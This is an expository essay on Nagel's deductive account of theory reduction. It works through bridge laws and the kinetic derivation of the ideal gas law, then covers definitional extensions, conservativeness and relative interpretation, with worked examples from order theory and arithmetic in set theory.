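# Reduction as Deduction: Definitional Extensions and the Relations Between Scientific Theories

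## Nagel's account of how one theory reduces to another

In the philosophy of science, reduction is a relation between two theories in which one rests on the other. Most of the standard examples come from physics and neighbouring sciences: the gas laws and statistical mechanics, chemistry and atomic physics, Newtonian mechanics and relativity theory. The best-known example is the claim that thermodynamics, the science of heat, reduces to mechanics, the science of motion and force. The meaning of this claim is not obvious, because mechanics deals with masses, positions, velocities and forces, and temperature is none of these. People can also measure temperature without knowing about molecules.

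The most influential answer comes from the American philosopher Ernest Nagel, who sketched it in 1949 and developed it fully in chapter 11 of *The Structure of Science* (1961). On his account, reducing thermodynamics to mechanics means deducing the laws of thermodynamics from those of mechanics, using statements that connect the two vocabularies. In *A Field Guide to Recent Work on the Foundations of Statistical Mechanics*, Frigg (2008) calls this the usually unacknowledged "background philosophy" of statistical mechanics. Philosophers have been more critical of it. Dizadji-Bahmani, Frigg and Hartmann (2010) defended it as the right analysis in *Who's Afraid of Nagelian Reduction?*, against what they took to be a widely held view.

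### Two theories and two directions

A theory here is a set of sentences in an interpreted language (one whose terms already have meanings), and it includes every sentence that follows deductively from the others. A conclusion follows deductively from premises if it must be true whenever they are all true. A theory's vocabulary is its descriptive terms, such as "mass", "pressure" or "temperature", not the words of logic and mathematics. T_b is the reducing theory, which Nagel calls the "primary science", and T_t is the reduced theory, which he calls the "secondary science". Crowther (2025), in *Another 100 Years of Quantum Interpretation?*, reads the b as "bottom" where T_b is the more fundamental theory, and as "better" where it is a more accurate successor to T_t.

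Physicists usually use "reduces to" in the opposite direction from philosophers, saying that special relativity reduces to Newtonian mechanics at low velocities, where philosophers would say that Newtonian mechanics reduces to special relativity. Rosaler (2018), in *Inter-Theory Relations in Physics*, connects these usages with two ordinary senses of the word. Physicists use it in the sense in which a complicated fraction reduces to a simpler one. Philosophers use it in the sense in which people speak of reducing mathematics to logic, which means absorbing something into a wider framework.

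Part of the difference is substantive. Thomas Nickles, the philosopher who drew attention to the reversal in 1973, noticed that physicists tend to mean a mathematical limit, in which some quantity in T_b becomes very small and the equations of T_t appear, whereas philosophers mean a derivation of Nagel's kind. The professions don't divide sharply, though, since, as Rosaler remarks, the proofs of the ideal gas law in physics textbooks are arguably reductions in the philosopher's sense. In that sense, T_t reduces to T_b.

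### Familiar and unfamiliar vocabularies

For Nagel, reduction is a kind of explanation that accounts for the laws of one domain using a theory usually devised for another. Many reductions puzzle nobody. Physicists first developed mechanics for point-masses, bodies whose size is small enough to ignore, and later extended it to rigid and deformable bodies. Galileo's laws of falling bodies became part of Newton's mechanics and theory of gravitation, which also covers the planets (strictly speaking, the laws follow from it only approximately). This changed people's outlook on the world but required no new concepts, since stones and planets both move by changing position in time. Nagel calls such reductions homogeneous, meaning that every descriptive term in the laws of T_t already occurs in T_b with roughly the same meaning.

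A reduction is heterogeneous when T_t has descriptive terms that T_b lacks, and these reductions do puzzle people. Nagel imagines a layman who understands temperature only as what a mercury thermometer measures. The layman can't make sense of the claim that some substance melts at fifteen thousand degrees, because the thermometer would vaporize long before. This difficulty goes away once he learns that laboratories also detect temperature through electrical resistance and the currents in thermocouples. He is more puzzled when he reads that the temperature of a gas is the mean kinetic energy of its molecules, and that no single molecule has a temperature. He no longer knows what it means to say that milk is at 10 °C. Some people conclude that hot and cold are mere appearances, others that molecules are a fiction, and others that temperature belongs to a "higher level" of nature which no account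 of molecules could explain. Nagel thought all these conclusions premature, because people reach them without having looked at how the derivation goes.

### The Boyle-Charles law

For his example Nagel takes one small piece of thermal physics, the Boyle-Charles law for ideal gases:

pV = kT

Here p is the pressure of the gas, V its volume and T its absolute temperature. The constant k depends on how much gas there is, and for one mole it is the gas constant, 8.314 joules per kelvin. Physicists often use the same letter for Boltzmann's constant, which is a different quantity.

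The premises come from the kinetic theory of gases. A gas consists of very many perfectly elastic spherical molecules, equal in mass and volume, and tiny compared with the average distance between them. They move constantly, obeying Newton's laws, and forces act on them only when they strike one another or the perfectly elastic walls of the container. Since nobody can determine the position and velocity of each molecule, the theory also needs a statistical assumption. If the volume is divided into many small equal cells and the range of possible velocities into many equal intervals, each pairing of a cell with an interval is a phase-cell. The assumption is that a molecule is equally likely to occupy any phase-cell, and that (with some qualifications about the total energy) the chance of its occupying a given one does not depend on which phase-cells the others occupy. The pressure is the average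 effect of the momentum that the molecules transfer to the walls.

Nagel leaves out the calculation, but a simplified version is short. Take a cubical box with sides of length L, and a molecule of mass m that moves towards one wall with velocity v_x. At each impact it rebounds and transfers momentum 2mv_x to the wall. It comes back after a time 2L/v_x. The average force on the wall is therefore mv_x²/L, and dividing by the wall's area, L², gives a pressure of mv_x²/V. Now add the contributions of all N molecules. The statistical assumption favours no direction of motion, so the average of v_x² is one third of the average of v², the square of the whole velocity. The total pressure is then Nm⟨v²⟩/3V, where the angle brackets mark an average. The kinetic energy of all the molecules together is E = Nm⟨v²⟩/2, and so:

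pV = 2E/3

Nagel describes E as the mean kinetic energy of the molecules, which is misleading if read as the energy of an average molecule, because E in this equation has to be the energy of the whole gas. Lavis, Kühn and Frigg (2021) use the whole gas's kinetic energy when they derive the law in *Becoming Large, Becoming Infinite*. Elsewhere, Frigg states the link between temperature and energy per molecule, as a mean energy of 3k_BT/2, where k_B is Boltzmann's constant. The two versions agree when the energy per molecule is multiplied by the number of molecules.

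Up to this point the word "temperature" has not occurred. But anyone who puts pV = 2E/3 beside pV = kT will see what would close the gap, and Nagel now introduces it as a further postulate:

2E/3 = kT

Substituting kT for 2E/3 gives pV = kT, the Boyle-Charles law.

By the postulate, one mole of an ideal gas at 300 K, the temperature of a warm room, has an energy E of 3/2 × 8.314 × 300, or about 3,741 joules. By the mechanical result, pV is two thirds of that, about 2,494 joules. If the gas occupies 0.0249 cubic metres, roughly 25 litres, its pressure is about 100 kilopascals, close to that of the atmosphere. Warming the gas to 330 K in the same container raises E to about 4,115 joules and the pressure to about 110 kilopascals. Mechanics and the statistical assumption let us calculate the pressure from the energy, but only the postulate lets us calculate the energy from a thermometer reading.

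The postulate concerns ideal gases. In *Is thermodynamics fundamental?*, te Vrugt, Needham and Schmitz (2022) object that "temperature is mean molecular kinetic energy" has become the textbook example of a successful reduction although it is false of many kinds of systems.

The premises also go well beyond mechanics, and Nagel admits that it is loose to describe this as a reduction to mechanics. Newton's axioms of motion are the most general part of the kinetic theory, but the theory also includes special hypotheses, for instance about the size of molecules, which physicists change when they turn from thin gases to dense ones or to liquids. He thinks that as long as the Newtonian axioms remain the most general premises, nobody will refuse to speak of a reduction to mechanics merely because a special hypothesis had to change.

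### Connectability and derivability

Nagel holds that the postulate about temperature is needed because, by a familiar rule of logic, a term cannot appear in the conclusion of a valid argument unless it appears in the premises. He discusses exceptions in a long footnote. From "the gas has pressure p" it follows that the gas has pressure p or the milk is hot, and from "all men are mortal" it follows that all hungry men are hungry mortals. In such arguments, however, any other term of the same kind could replace the new one. Suppose the kinetic theory by itself implied that pV = kT. Since nothing in its premises restricts what T stands for, the implication would hold equally if T were the age of the gas in seconds. Nagel similarly argues that if a law of heat could be derived in one of these ways, so could its denial, and the kinetic theory would have to be inconsistent. Other apparent exceptions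 rely on an unstated premise. For example, "Smith's shirt is red, so it is coloured" relies on the premise that whatever is red is coloured.

Any heterogeneous reduction must therefore meet two formal conditions. Let A be a term that occurs in the laws of T_t but not in the theoretical assumptions of T_b.

- **Connectability.** There must be additional assumptions that relate whatever A signifies to what the theoretical terms of T_b represent.
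- **Derivability.** With the help of these assumptions, all the laws of T_t, including those that contain A, must follow logically from the theoretical premises of T_b.

The connecting assumptions are now usually called "bridge laws", and the standard example is 2E/3 = kT. Derivability has one exception, which is that T_b need not yield the laws that T_t has merely borrowed. Every science borrows laws that it does not try to explain. Astronomers, for example, rely on optics and chemistry when they test gravitational theory with photographs.

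Connectability requires a link between A and the theoretical terms of T_b. It is not enough that A and some term of T_b can each be explained in terms of observable things. Nagel compares this to kinship terms. "Uncle" and "grandfather" are both definable from "male" and "parent", but "uncle" is not definable from "grandfather".

Derivability guarantees connectability, because a derivation requires a link between the theories' terms. The converse fails because a bridge law may run in one direction only, "if B, then A", where A is a term of T_t and B a term of T_b, and then B cannot simply replace A. John Kemeny and Paul Oppenheim had argued in 1956 that connection would suffice if every bridge law were a biconditional, "A if and only if B", which logicians would call an explicit definition of A. One could then rewrite any law of T_t by replacing A with B throughout. If the rewritten law did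 not already follow from T_b, one could add it to T_b as a new postulate, and the original law would follow from the enlarged theory. Nagel accepts the logic but doubts that adding a postulate this way necessarily explains anything.

The need for a bridge law is a fact about logic, and Nagel warns that it does not imply a gulf in nature between the mechanical and the thermal. Laplace imagined an intelligence that knew the position and momentum of every particle, and all the forces between them, and could predict the future in every detail. Nagel replies that this intelligence could not logically deduce any statement about temperature from that information alone, because the information does not contain the term "temperature". T_b and T_t are sets of statements, and reduction is a relation between them. Whether the properties of heat are deducible from the "natures" of molecules is, he thinks,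 an unanswerable question, since nobody can inspect those natures except by framing a theory of molecules and testing it.

### What kind of statement is a bridge law?

According to Nagel, the statement 2E/3 = kT could be one of three things. It could be true because of what its terms mean, so that anyone who fully understood "temperature" and "kinetic energy" would see that it was true. It could be a convention that scientists adopt to give a theoretical term an experimental use. Or it could be a factual hypothesis that a gas has a certain temperature whenever its molecules have a certain energy, which scientists would need evidence to establish.

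Nagel denies that the terms of the two theories are connected by meaning. "Temperature", as used in classical thermodynamics, is not synonymous with any phrase about molecules, and in standard expositions of the kinetic theory no one tries to establish the postulate by analysing what the words mean.

The choice between convention and hypothesis is harder. A defender of convention can point out that the kinetic theory is untestable until some rule ties its terms to measurable quantities. We can measure the temperature of a gas but not, directly, the energy of its molecules, so the postulate looks like the rule that makes temperature the measure of that energy, and no experiment could then refute it. But physicists can also tie other parts of the theory to experiment first, for example through the viscosity of the gas or the flow of heat in it. They can then calculate the molecular energy E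 from data other than temperatures and test whether it is proportional to T. If the theory is set out this way, the postulate is a hypothesis that could have turned out false.

Nagel accepts both descriptions. Which one is correct depends on how an exposition arranges the theory, particularly on whether the postulate is its only link between molecules and measurement. I think the argument supports this for a single exposition of the theory, but it leaves open what the postulate states about temperature itself. Later writers have disagreed about that. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Reduction* lists readings ranging from mere correlation of two properties to their identity, and reports that by 1970 Nagel himself allowed bridge laws to state identities between properties. Van Riel, in *Nagelian Reduction beyond the Nagel Model*, goes further and argues that the official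 model conflicts with the careful remarks about reduction that Nagel made while developing it.

Redefining "temperature" to mean molecular energy does not remove the need for an extra postulate in the derivation. Nagel calls this move "unwitting double talk". If we write T′ for temperature in the new sense, the kinetic theory yields pV = kT′ with no further assumption, but this is only pV = 2E/3 in a new notation. The law that Boyle and Charles's successors tested with thermometers concerns temperature in the old sense, T. To derive that law, we also need the statement that a gas with a given T′ has the corresponding T. This statement is the original postulate, and it is not true by definition.

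### Evidence and fertility

The two formal conditions are easy to satisfy if one may choose the premises freely, because one can invent assumptions that entail any given law. Nagel therefore adds conditions on the worth of the premises and on what scientists can do with them.

One is independent support. There must be real evidence for the premises of T_b, though he says it would be too much to demand that they be known to be true. The kinetic theory had such evidence. The proportions in which substances combine gave chemists grounds for believing in molecules before anyone reduced thermodynamics to mechanics, and the laws of motion had been confirmed in many fields that have nothing to do with gases.

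The other is fertility, meaning that T_b should suggest ways of developing T_t and should add to its laws or correct them. Nagel expects that physicists would be unimpressed by the kinetic theory if it yielded only the Boyle-Charles law. The theory would then be, in his words, "dead wood from which only artificially suspended fruit could be gathered". Physicists already knew the law and knew that it fits only gases far from the point of liquefying, and the only evidence for the postulate about temperature would be the law it had helped to derive.

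Reducing the ideal gas law to mechanics also lets physicists improve on it. They can drop the assumption that molecules have negligible size and add a force of attraction between them, while keeping the same laws of motion and the same basic picture of molecules. The result is van der Waals' law, which fits real gases better. For one mole of carbon dioxide in a one-litre vessel at 300 K, the ideal gas law gives a pressure of about 2.49 megapascals, while van der Waals' law, with the usual constants for that gas, gives about 2.24.

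Laws that seemed unrelated also turn out to depend on one another. In classical thermodynamics, the Boyle-Charles law and the second law (that the entropy of a closed system never diminishes) are separate assumptions, but Nagel counts both as derivable from statistical mechanics. The constant k provides a less direct connection. It depends on the number of molecules in the sample, and so on Avogadro's number. Physicists can calculate that number from thermal measurements, from the jittering of small particles in a liquid (Brownian motion) and from the structure of crystals, and the values agree well. Evidence from crystals therefore bears indirectly on a law about gases, and the postulate linking temperature to energy no longer looks ad hoc.

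Nagel holds that whether one theory reduces to another depends on when the question is asked, because evidence and theories both change. Thermodynamics reduces to the statistical mechanics that Boltzmann helped to create, but not to the mechanics of 1700, which had no statistical assumptions about molecules. A claim that biology is, or is not, reducible to physics is therefore incomplete unless it specifies which versions of biology and physics are involved.

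### Explanation and the unity of science

Nagel's account has the same structure as the theory of explanation that dominated philosophy of science when he wrote. The classic statement of that theory is Hempel and Oppenheim's *Studies in the Logic of Explanation* (1948). The theory later became known as the deductive-nomological model, from the Greek *nomos*, law. In one of their examples, a mercury thermometer is plunged into hot water, and the mercury drops slightly before rising fast. To explain this, we cite particular conditions (a glass tube partly full of mercury, hot water around it) and general laws (how glass and mercury expand, how slowly glass conducts heat), and deduce that the column first falls and then rises. The sentence describing what needs explaining is the *explanandum*, and the sentences that explain it are the *explanans*. Hempel and Oppenheim require that the explanandum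 follow logically from the explanans, that the explanans contain at least one general law that the deduction needs, and that the explanans be testable and true.

The model covers laws as well as events. Hempel and Oppenheim explain Galileo's law of falling bodies by deducing it from Newton's laws together with the mass and radius of the earth. Nagelian reduction has the same structure, but it deduces a whole theory instead of a single law and adds bridge laws where the two theories' vocabularies differ. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intertheory Relations in Physics*, the main advantage of this structure is that deduction preserves truth. If T_b, the bridge laws and any auxiliary assumptions are true, T_t must be true as well, and its past successes are no accident.

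Hempel and Oppenheim considered requiring only that the explanans be well confirmed, but decided against it because an account could then be a correct explanation in one decade and stop being one in the next. Nagel, by contrast, asks for evidence available at the time, and accepts that whether one theory reduces to another may change with the date. He would not be impressed by a deduction of nuclear physics from purely mechanical assumptions that nobody had any reason to believe.

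Both accounts came from logical empiricism, a movement of scientifically minded philosophers who hoped to show that the sciences form a unity. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, two of its leading members, Otto Neurath and Rudolf Carnap, thought of reduction in the early 1930s as translation, or at least as gathering all knowledge into one common language. Nagel keeps the interest in unity but does not need translation, since a bridge law can connect the terms of two theories without giving the meaning of any term. He also doesn't think scientists should always hurry to reduce one theory to another. In 1961 he wrote that even if biology were reducible to quantum mechanics, the gene theory might still be the better instrument for studying heredity.

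## What a definitional extension is

The bridge laws Kemeny and Oppenheim had in mind take the form "A if and only if B". Mathematicians write such statements whenever they introduce a new word, and logicians have worked out exactly what these statements can add to a theory.

### Explicit definitions

Suppose we want to add a new predicate, P, to the vocabulary of a theory T_b. An explicit definition of P is a sentence of the form

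for all x, P(x) if and only if φ(x)

where φ(x) is a formula in T_b's vocabulary. A formula is an expression that becomes true or false once we choose a value for x, and the simplest way to build one is to combine T_b's own predicates with "and", "not", "all" and "some". If T_b has the predicate "is a parent of", we can define "x is a grandparent" as "there are y and z such that x is a parent of y and y is a parent of z". Predicates that relate several things work in the same way, with P(x, y) on the left and φ(x, y) on the right.

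The formula φ must not contain P, and any free variable in it (one that no "all" or "some" governs) must also appear on the left. An example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Definitions* (2008) shows why the second condition is needed. Someone stipulates that x is G if and only if x is greater than y and less than 10. Then 5 is G if y is 1 but not if y is 7, so in ordinary arithmetic the stipulation leads to a contradiction. The definition would have been fine with 3 in place of y.

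Definitions of names need an extra condition. To define a name c, we write "for all y, y = c if and only if ψ(y)". This implies that exactly one thing satisfies ψ, which is a claim in the old vocabulary. *Morita Equivalence* (Barrett and Halvorson 2015) therefore requires that T_b already imply this claim, and it sets a similar condition for function symbols. Without this condition, one could define c as the greatest whole number and deduce that there is a greatest whole number.

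A definitional extension of T_b consists of T_b, one explicit definition for each new symbol, and everything that follows from these together. If D is the set of definitions, we can write the extension as T_b + D.

### Why definitions are harmless

Definitions enlarge a theory's vocabulary without changing what the theory implies about its original subject matter. Logicians make this precise using two properties, eliminability and conservativeness.

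Eliminability means that for every sentence A containing P there is a sentence A* in the old vocabulary such that T_b + D implies "A if and only if A*". We get A* by replacing P with φ throughout A, renaming variables if they clash. Given D, P and φ are true of the same things, so exchanging them can't change the truth of a sentence whose other parts are predicates of T_b and logical words.

Conservativeness means that if T_b + D implies a sentence B in the old vocabulary, then T_b alone implies B. This holds because replacing P with φ on every line turns any proof of B from T_b + D into a proof of B from T_b alone. The axioms of T_b and the sentence B stay the same, because P does not occur in them. Each logical step remains valid, and the definition becomes "for all x, φ(x) if and only if φ(x)", which is a truth of logic.

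Another proof uses models. A model of a theory is a collection of objects (the domain), together with a choice of which objects each predicate applies to, that makes every sentence of the theory true. Any model of T_b becomes a model of T_b + D if we let P apply to exactly the objects that satisfy φ, and no other choice for P works. If B is false in some model of T_b, it is still false after we add P, so T_b + D does not imply B either. Definitions therefore cannot make a consistent theory inconsistent, as Lefever and Székely (2018) remark in *On Generalization of Definitional Equivalence to Languages with Non-Disjoint Signatures*.

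One-way bridge laws are weaker than definitions. If P is new, the law "if φ(x), then P(x)" is conservative, since we can again let P apply to whatever satisfies φ. But it doesn't let us eliminate P, because P might apply to other things as well. A pair of one-way laws may not even be conservative. Together, "if φ(x), then P(x)" and "if P(x), then ψ(x)" imply that whatever satisfies φ satisfies ψ, which T_b may not imply.

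Together, the two properties ensure that T_b + D implies a law A of T_t exactly when T_b alone implies the translation A*. We can therefore test whether proposed definitions reduce T_t to T_b by checking whether the translations of T_t's laws are theorems of T_b. Kemeny and Oppenheim proposed adding a rewritten law to T_b as a postulate, but this changes T_b, which definitions alone can never do.

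### Strict order from partial order

A small example shows all of this at work. Let T_b be the theory of partial orders. Its only predicate besides identity is ≤, and it has three axioms:

1. x ≤ x. (Reflexivity)
2. If x ≤ y and y ≤ x, then x = y. (Antisymmetry)
3. If x ≤ y and y ≤ z, then x ≤ z. (Transitivity)

The whole numbers in their usual order satisfy these axioms. So do the sets of people in a room, if ≤ means "is included in". The order is called partial because two things may be unrelated. For example, neither the set containing only Ann nor the set containing only Bob is included in the other.

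Let T_t be the theory of strict orders. Its only predicate is <, and it has two axioms: nothing is < itself (irreflexivity), and if x < y and y < z, then x < z (transitivity). To reduce T_t to T_b, we define the strict order:

x < y if and only if x ≤ y and x ≠ y

Irreflexivity follows at once. If x < x, then by the definition x ≠ x, which is impossible.

For transitivity, suppose that x < y and y < z. By the definition, x ≤ y, x ≠ y and y ≤ z, so axiom 3 gives x ≤ z. To show that x ≠ z, suppose that x = z. Then y ≤ z becomes y ≤ x. Since x ≤ y, axiom 2 gives x = y, which contradicts x ≠ y. So x ≠ z, and by the definition x < z.

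Every theorem of T_t follows from these two axioms, so the reduction is complete. We could also have left out the symbol <. The transitivity law translates to "if x ≤ y, x ≠ y, y ≤ z and y ≠ z, then x ≤ z and x ≠ z", which T_b implies without the definition of <.

Neither proof used axiom 1, but we need it to recover ≤ from <. Starting from <, we can define x ≤ y as "x < y or x = y" and deduce all three axioms of T_b. Reflexivity ensures that if we define < from ≤ and then ≤ from <, we get back the original relation. Barrett and Halvorson mention the corresponding fact about linear orders, in which any two things are related, as an example of definitional equivalence. Two theories are definitionally equivalent when each can define the other's terms in a compatible way. Scientific reductions rarely run in both directions like this.

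### Two uses of the phrase

Logicians such as Barrett and Halvorson apply the term "definitional extension" to T_b + D, whereas the philosopher of physics Jeremy Butterfield applies it to T_t. In *Emergence, Reduction and Supervenience* (2011), he calls T_t a definitional extension of T_b if we can add a set D of definitions of T_t's terms to T_b so that T_t becomes a sub-theory of T_b + D, meaning that all T_t's theorems are also theorems of T_b + D. He and the physicist Chris Isham had already used the phrase this way in *On the Emergence of Time in Quantum Gravity* (1998).

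In the order example, the logician's definitional extension has both ≤ and < in its vocabulary, and all the theorems about either. Butterfield uses the term for the theory of strict order alone. A logician would find it odd to call this an extension of T_b, since it contains none of T_b's sentences about ≤. This difference in usage involves no disagreement about logic. In the logicians' terms, Butterfield requires T_t to be part of some definitional extension of T_b. He takes this condition to be the core of Nagel's account, with the definitions as bridge laws.

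Butterfield also assumes that the theories have no descriptive terms in common, in case the same word means different things in each. This still allows the reductions that Nagel called homogeneous. If "mass" occurs in both theories, we can write it as mass_t in one and mass_b in the other, and then add the definition that a body's mass_t is its mass_b. The definition makes explicit an assumption that would have gone unstated if both theories had used the same word.

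### Arithmetic inside set theory

In the order example, both theories were about the same objects, but the two theories in a reduction are usually about different ones. For instance, set theory is about sets and arithmetic is about numbers, yet mathematicians commonly regard arithmetic as reducible to set theory.

The usual axioms for arithmetic are those of Peano arithmetic (PA). They concern zero, addition, multiplication and the successor operation S, which takes each number to the next. The usual axioms for set theory are those of Zermelo–Fraenkel set theory (ZF), whose only predicate besides identity is "is a member of". A standard way to define numbers as sets, due to John von Neumann, identifies 0 with the empty set and the successor of x with the set that contains x and all the members of x. Then 1 is {0}, 2 is {0, 1}, 3 is {0, 1, 2} and so on. A number is any set that belongs to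 every collection that contains 0 and the successor of each of the collection's members.

These definitions are not enough by themselves. In arithmetic, it is a theorem that everything except 0 is a successor. If "everything" ranges over all sets, this is false, since the set {1} is neither 0 nor the successor of any set. We have to restrict the sentence to the sets that are numbers.

Joosten and Visser (2000), in *The Interpretability Logic Of All Reasonable Arithmetical Theories*, describe the general method, relative interpretation, which comes from Alfred Tarski, Andrzej Mostowski and Raphael Robinson. One chooses a formula δ(x) in T_b's vocabulary to define the domain of T_t, and a formula in the same vocabulary for each predicate of T_t. The translation keeps the connectives, such as "and" and "not", but changes the quantifiers. "For all x, A" becomes "for all x, if δ(x), then A*",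 and "for some x, A" becomes "for some x, δ(x) and A*", where A* is the translation of A. The method succeeds if T_b implies the translation of every axiom of T_t.

For arithmetic, δ(x) is "x is a number" in the sense just given, and the translated axioms are not hard to deduce. Zero is not a successor, because every successor has a member and the empty set has none. Different numbers have different successors, because if x and y were different but had the same successor, each would be a member of the other, and an axiom of ZF forbids this.

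The principle of induction is that if 0 has a property, and the successor of every number with the property has it too, then all numbers have it. In ZF, we can form the set of numbers that have the property. This set contains 0 and the successor of each of its members, so by the definition of "number" every number belongs to it.

Addition is harder to define, because the axioms of PA describe it step by step, with the equations m + 0 = m and m + S(n) = S(m + n). The second equation uses "+" on both sides, so the two equations are not an explicit definition. In set theory we can give one by quantifying over functions, which are themselves sets. We define m + n = z to hold if and only if there is a function f, defined on the numbers from 0 to n, such that f(0) = m, f(n) = z, and f(S(i)) = S(f(i)) for every i below n. For example, when we add 2 to 3, f takes the values 3, 4 and 5. Multiplication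 can be defined similarly.

We can deduce more arithmetic in this way than PA contains. Freire (2019), in *Does set theory really ground arithmetic truth?*, gives the example of Goodstein's theorem, which states that certain sequences of whole numbers eventually reach zero, however large they become. The theorem's translation is a theorem of ZF, but PA does not imply the theorem itself. Freire proves that whenever ZF interprets PA in a well-founded way, ZF implies the translation of some sentence that PA does not imply. Well-founded roughly means that every nonempty set of the objects that serve as numbers has a least member.

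This does not conflict with conservativeness, because the translation of Goodstein's theorem was already a theorem of ZF. Conservativeness rules out new theorems in T_b's own vocabulary, but the extension can still prove statements in T_t's vocabulary that T_t cannot. When Nagel asked that a reduction be fertile, he partly meant that T_b should add to the laws of T_t in this way.

A relative interpretation can also build objects that look unlike anything in T_b's domain. Joosten and Visser give the example of two-dimensional elliptic geometry, which has no parallels. To interpret it in three-dimensional Euclidean geometry, we choose a point O and let "point" mean a Euclidean line through O and "line" mean a Euclidean plane through O. Any two distinct planes through O intersect in a line through O, so any two distinct "lines" meet in a "point". Anyone who accepts Euclidean geometry can therefore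 reason about elliptic geometry without assuming anything more about space.

Sometimes several objects of T_b must represent one object of T_t. For example, if we interpret fractions as pairs of whole numbers, (1, 2) and (2, 4) both represent one half. We therefore translate "is the same fraction as" by a condition weaker than identity, counting (a, b) and (c, d) as the same if ad = bc. Barrett and Halvorson extend the notion of definition to cover such cases. They allow a new sort of object to be explicitly defined as the pairs of old objects, a selection of old objects, two old sorts combined, or the classes into which some relation of sameness divides an old sort. They prove that these definitions are conservative too. Eliminating the new terms requires extra care, because we can't translate a formula about the new objects until we specify how they correspond to old ones.

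### What the definitions may be like

The definitions so far have been short and natural, but the logic doesn't require them to be. Butterfield emphasizes how few conditions a definition has to meet.

Choosing definitions that work can take skill, imagination and luck. If we had defined x < y as x ≤ y, irreflexivity would have failed. But more than one definition may work. We could have defined x < y as "y ≤ x and x ≠ y", which reverses the order, or even as "x ≠ x", which makes < true of nothing, and both axioms of strict order would still have followed. A successful deduction therefore doesn't show that the definition captures what people meant by the term.

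Definitions can also be of any length. Butterfield allows for definitions a million pages long that no one will ever write down, and mathematics has produced much longer ones. In the 1950s the French mathematicians who wrote as Nicolas Bourbaki defined the number 1 in a footnote of their treatise on set theory. Solovay (1998) calculated that the term, written out in full, has about 4.5 trillion symbols, which would fill about one and a half billion pages at 3,000 symbols per page. Mathias (1999), in *The ineffable name of 1*, announced a paper with the exact number in its title, "A term of length 4,523,659,424,929". This is the length in Bourbaki's original version, which takes the ordered pair as basic. If the pair is also defined, in Kazimierz Kuratowski's way, Solovay's figure rises to about 2.41 × 10⁵⁴ symbols.

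Eliminability is a fact about what can be deduced, and it may have no practical use. Each definition must be finitely long. Whether it makes sense to allow infinitely long definitions is a question about supervenience.

An explicit definition states only that P and φ are co-extensive, meaning that they apply to the same things. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes three degrees to which a definition can fit a term already in use. It may have no actual counterexamples, have no possible counterexamples, or give the sense of the term. "George Washington is the first President of the United States" fits only to the first degree, since someone else might have been elected. "Water is H₂O" has no possible counterexamples, on a widely held view, but it doesn't give the sense of "water", which people understood before they knew any chemistry. The formal notion of reduction requires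 only the first degree. Butterfield agrees that two properties may need more than co-extension to count as the same property, but he keeps that question separate from the definition. He also allows functional definitions, which pick out a property by its typical causes and effects.

### Getting new objects

If definitions state only that predicates apply to the same objects, it is hard to see how T_b could yield the objects of T_t when the two theories seem to be about different objects. Butterfield describes three tactics for addressing this problem, and people often combine them.

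One tactic is to identify the objects of T_t with objects of T_b. Light and electromagnetic waves seemed to be different things until Maxwell identified them, after which optics needed no objects of its own. Another is logical construction, where we accept something built from T_b's objects as a replacement for the objects of T_t. Butterfield imagines the mathematician Leopold Kronecker, who said that God made the integers, coming to accept Frege's or Russell's constructions in place of the integers. The last tactic, which Butterfield calls "curly brackets", is to use sets, which can supply objects with almost any structure that a theory might need.

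It is so easy to define new objects as sets that we may wonder whether we have defined the right ones. Kuratowski, for example, defined the ordered pair ⟨x, y⟩ as the set {{x}, {x, y}}. Mathematicians need ordered pairs to satisfy one condition, that ⟨x, y⟩ = ⟨u, v⟩ exactly when x = u and y = v, and the definition guarantees this. It also implies that x is a member of a member of ⟨x, y⟩, which nobody had believed about pairs before. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats this as harmless, since the definition is meant to preserve the function of pairs and not everything people thought about them. The same defence works for von Neumann's definition of the numbers, which implies that 3 is a member of 7.

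The defence is less convincing for objects we can observe and measure. A set with the right structure could replace a beam of light in a calculation, but it would not illuminate anything. Maxwell's identification was a discovery about light, and evidence could have counted against it.

### Logic, sets and calculus

Whether a term is definable in T_b depends on the operations we may use to build φ. Philosophers have traditionally allowed only the logical ones, "and", "not", "all" and "some". Butterfield and Isham trace this habit to the success of logic in the foundations of mathematics. Logicians can in effect deduce all of classical pure mathematics from set theory, using only these operations to frame definitions.

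In physics, even the mechanics of a few particles that attract one another by gravity uses calculus, which is built from the basic notions of set theory through many definitions. A particle's velocity at time t, for instance, is the derivative of its position x. Without the notation of calculus, we would have to define it as the number v such that for every ε > 0 there is a δ > 0 such that (x(t + h) − x(t))/h differs from v by less than ε whenever 0 < |h| < δ. This definition is clumsy even though it still uses real numbers and functions, which must themselves be defined from sets.

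Some definitions are impossible if φ may use too few operations. Suppose φ may contain only addition, multiplication and the order of the real numbers, along with the quantifiers "for all real numbers" and "for some real number". Tarski's work on the algebra of the real numbers implies that such a formula can define only sets made up of finitely many points and intervals. A weight that bounces forever on a frictionless spring passes its midpoint at infinitely many separate moments, so no formula of this kind defines the set of those moments. But if φ may also contain derivatives and quantify over functions, we can easily define the set. In suitable units, the position of the weight is the function x such that x″ = −x, x(0) = 1 and x′(0) = 0, and the set contains every moment t at which x(t) = 0.

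Butterfield and Isham therefore include the standard operations of mathematics, such as differentiation and integration, in the logic that underlies T_b. They point out that much more of physics then becomes definable, including the probability measure that statistical mechanics uses for an isolated system (the microcanonical measure). Including these operations seems reasonable, since physicists who claim to have deduced a law from mechanics assume they can use calculus. But whether T_t reduces to T_b then depends on which operations are allowed, so anyone who claims or denies the reduction should specify them. Adding set theory to a theory of particles also means adding new axioms, and the proof of conservativeness above covers only the definitions that come afterwards.

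### New symbols and terms already in use

That proof assumed that P was new. When a mathematician introduces a new symbol, its definition can't be mistaken, because the definition gives the symbol whatever meaning it has. But the terms of T_t, such as "temperature", were usually in use long before anyone proposed to define them in the vocabulary of T_b. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy contrasts stipulative definitions, which assign a meaning regardless of earlier use, with descriptive ones, which also have to fit a term's existing use.

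The same sentence can be a definition or a bridge law, depending on whether the symbol it introduces already has a meaning. For positive whole numbers, let x ≤ y mean that x divides y without remainder. This is a partial order, so we can define x < y as before, as "x ≤ y and x ≠ y". If < is a new symbol, it now means "divides and is different from", and the sentence is true by definition. But if < already means "is smaller than", the sentence is a bridge law, and it is false, because 2 is smaller than 3 but does not divide it. If we add it to what we know about 2 and 3, we get a contradiction.

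Irreflexivity and transitivity still follow from the false bridge law by the same proofs, and both are true of "smaller than". So the bridge law may be false even when every law we deduce is true.

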